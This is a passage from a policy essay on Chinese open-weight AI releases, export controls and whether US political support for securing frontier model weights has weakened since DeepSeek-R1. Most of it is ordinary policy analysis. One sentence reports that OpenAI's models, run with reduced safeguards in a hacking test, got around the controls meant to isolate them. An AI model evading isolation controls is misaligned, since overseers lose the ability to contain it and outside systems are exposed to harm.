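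Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead Beijing to stop open releases, because the best models can require millions of dollars' worth of hardware and the government already monitors Chinese internet users closely. He considers cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more likely reason for a crackdown, but wrote in August that the risk had evidently not yet seemed serious enough to Beijing to prompt one. Mark Witzke, a researcher on US-China technology policy, told Shen (2026) that as Chinese models approach Mythos in hacking and biology, Beijing may decide that they are too dangerous to release.

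GLM-5.3 was the first real test of these predictions. Z.AI recognized the danger, since it delayed the weights and at first gave access to selected security partners, but it still planned to publish them after two weeks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with OpenAI and Anthropic's lasting requirement that organizations register before using their most capable hacking models. Two weeks may be enough to improve a model's refusals, but anyone with the weights can remove them, and other companies get little time to fix their software.

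Beijing has since announced draft export controls that signaled a potential shift away from open weights, according to Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS. Moonshot still published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4. Some Chinese labs are also tightening their license terms, and the House committees found that new licenses require certain large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. This requirement affects law-abiding companies, but a criminal who has the weights can ignore it.

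If China stopped publishing its best models, securing American weights would prevent more misuse. With the four-month unreleased lead assumed earlier and a public gap of six months, good security can keep a version without safeguards from criminals for up to ten months. If Chinese labs keep their equivalents private and the next developer takes a year to publish one, the maximum rises to 16 months.

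An export ban would achieve this only if it kept the weights themselves from spreading. Beijing might let Chinese companies download a model but forbid them to share it abroad, in which case a single leaked copy would defeat the ban. It might also forbid only the most dangerous releases. CNAS warns that without reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities, officials could set the threshold wrong and allow the release of a harmful model.

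A Chinese ban on publishing model weights would not slow China's government, which could still use the models its labs kept private. It would give criminals more reason to steal those labs' weights, which they can now download for free. Models already published would remain available. GLM-5.3 will become less useful to attackers as software companies fix the flaws it can find, but organizations that rarely update their systems will remain exposed to it for years.

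## Whether political support for securing weights has weakened

In *DeepSeek’s success isn’t much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*, Greenblatt remarked in passing that a more competitive Chinese industry made security look "especially less politically viable." He gave no reason, but one possible reason is that politicians would struggle to defend expensive security for American models when anyone can download a Chinese one nearly as good.

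The remark can now be checked as a prediction against nearly two years of policy. If he was right, officials should have dropped or weakened measures that protect American labs from theft. They may instead have kept supporting those measures while turning most of their attention to distillation and to competing with Chinese open models, which would look much the same without a close look at the policies.

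The table lists the main evidence. The latest entry is a proposal from *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026), which Just Security published on November 30.

| Date | Measure | Main reason given | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | National lead | Protecting American AI in general; promoting American open models |
| June 2, 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | Defense against AI-assisted hacking | Testing of new models, with one clause on theft |
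| June 5, 2026 | National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) | National lead | Security of labs and data centers; outputs |
| July 2026 | Treasury's threats of sanctions | Protecting American companies' property | Outputs |
| August 2026 | Framework for testing models | Defense against AI-assisted hacking | Government access before release; weight security unknown |
| November 20, 2026 | House committees' report | Dependence on China | American use of Chinese models; outputs |
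| November 30, 2026 | Proposal for eight presidential measures | National security | Security of the labs |

### Measures that would protect weights

Six months after DeepSeek-R1 came out, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which included a section called "Protect Commercial and Government AI Innovations." In the plan, the White House also promised to keep adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment," which is the national-lead rationale. Covino, who had argued that DeepSeek's success made security more urgent, welcomed the plan in a response for IAPS. He thought it would be a shame for America to invest enormously in AI only for someone to steal or sabotage the result.

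The administration also wanted some American weights to be published. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), as archived by AGORA, says the country needs "leading open models founded on American values" because such models have "geostrategic value." The plan left each developer to decide whether to publish its weights. Promoting open models is consistent with guarding closed ones, but the combination shows that competing with Chinese open models was already a goal in 2025.

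In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created the voluntary 30-day testing scheme. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes it American policy to protect intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries," but it doesn't require developers to secure anything.

The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) describes the order as a scaled-back version of an earlier draft. Trump had planned to sign that draft on May 21 but rejected it hours before, reportedly after his former AI czar, David Sacks, raised concerns. Trump's opposition to heavy regulation is a simpler explanation for the change than the weakening Greenblatt expected. In the order, he refuses to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation," and a president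 with that view would probably avoid security mandates however far behind China was.

Three days later Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is the best evidence that official support has survived. It gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA 120 days, until October 3, to form partnerships with willing companies to help secure "America’s most cutting-edge AI technologies." The agencies may share intelligence about threats, help vet staff, stage mock attacks, improve data center security and support research that companies can't do alone.

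The memo mentions distillation but not weights. Most of this help would still make weights harder to steal, and better data center security in particular does little against distillation. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes the aim as preventing advanced models from being "stolen, copied or compromised."

NSPM-11's stated goal is "a decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries. It also requires agencies to ensure that no adversary or company can disable an AI system that American forces rely on, or materially modify one without the government's knowledge and approval. That requirement is a reason for security whether or not the United States leads in AI.

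The memo falls far short of the compulsory standards for all developers that Mahmood wants. Companies can decline the help it offers, and the baseline security practices it orders apply to the national security agencies. The reports that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3 appeared two months after the October deadline, although the assessments behind them may be older.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities. So far, the administration has been willing to issue orders over the release of a dangerous model but has relied on cooperation to secure its weights.

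### The unpublished testing framework

The White House finalized the framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it by September 10, according to CBS News. In *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, Tucker (2026) described the safety measures under discussion as secret and reported that lawmakers had attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" AI strategy. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* which models it covered and who had access to it.

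Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the framework covers weight security. The June order that created the framework doesn't call for it. The order directs the NSA to decide which models count as "covered frontier models," based on their hacking abilities, and lets developers give the government early access to them. The order's cybersecurity and insider-risk protections apply to that access. They should help keep a model from leaking through the government, but they don't make the company's own copy more secure.

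Early access could create another target. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive details of models and cyber threats might attract attackers.

Conner's title calls the scheme a "de facto" licensing system, even though the order says nothing in it authorizes mandatory licensing. If the framework works like a license in practice, officials could make good security a condition of approval. That would give them more influence over weight security than anything in NSPM-11 does, but no public evidence shows they have used the framework this way.

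The order's reason for testing models is closer to the safety rationale than to the national-lead rationale, because a model that can break into hospitals or power grids is dangerous whichever country leads in AI. The Congressional Research Service nevertheless sees an apparent shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to AI security, such as protecting AI from cyberattacks. Securing weights is part of AI security, so the shift should have helped it. Chinese competition can't have started the shift, since Trump rescinded President Biden's safety order on January 20, 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1.

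### How "theft" came to mean distillation

American officials often talked about AI theft in 2026, but they usually meant distillation. After the White House accused China of large-scale copying in April, the State Department cabled a worldwide warning that named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*.

The language became harsher after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, which set off a fall in American technology shares, according to Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026). Lawfare reported that Kratsios described covert distillation as "aimed at stealing proprietary U.S. technology." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that if foreign models were stealing from American companies, "we have the ability to sanction them because of this theft." Asia Times reported that he planned to investigate whether China's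 leading open-weight models had been built from illegally harvested American knowledge.

Bessent also threatened to put Chinese companies on the Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology. He distinguished this from an attack on open models, writing that "open source is not open season on American IP" (The Express Tribune, 2026).

These threats rest on a property argument. They would punish a Chinese lab for using an American company's outputs but would do nothing to secure the weights. The number of official statements about "theft" suggests that support for protecting American models is rising fast, but it provides almost no evidence about support for weight security.

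Congress was already focusing on routes other than weight theft in 2025. HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report* summarizes an investigation that found DeepSeek had very likely used unlawful distillation. The committee's two main recommendations were to tighten export controls while addressing the risks of Chinese models, and to prepare for strategic surprise in advanced AI. So distillation did not suddenly replace weight theft as a concern in Congress when Kimi K3 appeared.

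Distillation is also an easier political target than weight theft. Anthropic has named the labs it blames for distillation, but no state is publicly known to have stolen frontier weights. Sanctions fall on Chinese companies, while stricter security would slow and inconvenience American ones. An article in Just Security argues for sanctions and Entity List designations on the grounds that companies' technical defenses haven't changed the incentives of Chinese labs. That reasoning makes sense for distillation, since the company being copied has to keep serving customers. It applies poorly to weight theft, because if a state steals weights secretly, there may be no one to sanction.

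### Competing with Chinese open models

The House committees that reported in November were mainly worried about Americans using Chinese models. Their investigation began in April with the "growing adoption" of those models (House Homeland Security Committee, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks*, 2026). The committees also examined whether American strategy left companies to choose between expensive proprietary models and cheap Chinese ones (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026).

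The committees compare the danger of Chinese AI models to that of Huawei's equipment. The House Homeland Security Committee says small American phone carriers kept buying that equipment after a 2012 warning because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace equipment from Huawei and another Chinese company, ZTE. The committees think AI models could be even harder to remove, because developers can adapt and rename them and build them into other products without disclosing their origin.

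The report makes 12 recommendations. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists several of them:

- an American open-weight AI initiative
- a standard for where models come from, and an "AI bill of materials" that would list a product's components
- a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure
- systematic evaluation of Chinese models.

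None of these would protect American weights. Another group, on penalizing illicit extraction, concerns model outputs. The longest group covers sharing information about threats and strengthening defenses, which could also help a lab guard its weights. But an investigation into why Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese models was unlikely to focus on how OpenAI secures its weights, so the report is weak evidence that the committees care less about weight theft than they used to.

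President Trump has gone further than the committees by threatening to block American access to Chinese models, according to DW. A block might reduce dependence on China, but it wouldn't make American models harder to steal, and foreign criminals could still download the Chinese ones.

The administration seems reluctant to oppose open models in general. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the administration wants to preserve open development while taking a hard line on China, although it had earlier considered Entity List designations to address the risks of open models. American companies also depend on some of the labs that the administration accuses of wrongdoing. PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* notes that Anysphere based a recent product on one of Moonshot's models.

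An American open-weight initiative could eventually weaken the case for secrecy more than Chinese models have. If American developers, with government help, published models close to their own frontier, securing their remaining weights would do much less to protect ordinary commercial capabilities.

### Hawks and safety advocates

Several people who want America to beat China have kept asking for better security since Chinese models became competitive. Sponsors introduced the House bill for an NSA security playbook five months after R1's release. Mahmood argued for compulsory standards in 2026 while conceding that the American lead was slight. Feldman and colleagues argue that the federal government must treat the security of frontier labs as a national security responsibility instead of a private business decision. They addressed their eight measures to the president four months after the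 release of Kimi K3, when the objection that China could simply build its own models was stronger than ever.

Anthropic's *2028* comes closest to being evidence that support has weakened, because it leaves weight security out of its proposals for extending the American lead. Anthropic's safety policy still includes weight security commitments, so the omission doesn't show that the company has lost interest. But it suggests that advocates of a larger lead can now make their case with chips, distillation and exports alone. Politicians rarely announce that they have lost interest in a policy, so a gradual loss of support would probably show up as omissions like this one.

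Recent events have given people worried about safety reasons, largely unrelated to China, to support securing weights. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require frontier developers to secure the systems they control. It cites the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models, running with reduced safeguards for a hacking test, got around the controls meant to isolate them. The proposal covers much more than weights, but it calls for a legal requirement, which the White House has avoided. OpenAI also warns that defenders may have only a brief advantage before attackers get similar tools.

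Other safety advocates have turned their attention to open models. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) wants safer American open-weight models to become a national priority, because the world will otherwise rely on Chinese ones. He appeals to American leadership to advance a safety goal. The SL5 Task Force likewise appeals to both national security and safety.

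These mixed reasons make it hard to identify advocates whose reasons have changed. An advocate who talks about China to Congress and about loss of control to researchers may have had both concerns all along. Policymakers in Washington also prefer to talk in terms of security, which gives safety advocates an incentive to do the same.

### Fallen support or divided attention

On balance, the record suggests a shift in attention more than a fall in support. The administration included protection of American AI in its 2025 plan. In 2026, after more than a year of competitive Chinese models, it ordered more practical help for labs. None of the official measures in the table treats Chinese progress as a reason to leave American models less secure. But most of the new threats and recommendations since July concern distillation or Chinese open models.

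The record is not enough to tell whether Greenblatt was right. He compared a world with a strong Chinese industry to one without it, so support could have grown since 2025 and still be lower than if China had stayed far behind. Support could also have fallen since NSPM-11, the clearest official commitment to lab security, which came six weeks before Kimi K3 and more than two months before Z.AI's GLM-5.3. Some of the relevant policy is also secret, since NSPM-11 called for a classified annex in addition to the unpublished framework.

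Above all, these measures have required little of American companies. Politicians can favor voluntary partnerships without choosing between security and speed, so their support is little evidence of how much would remain if security requirements were a real burden on companies. A vote on mandatory standards like those Mahmood wants would be a much better test, particularly just after a Chinese lab had published another model close to the American frontier.
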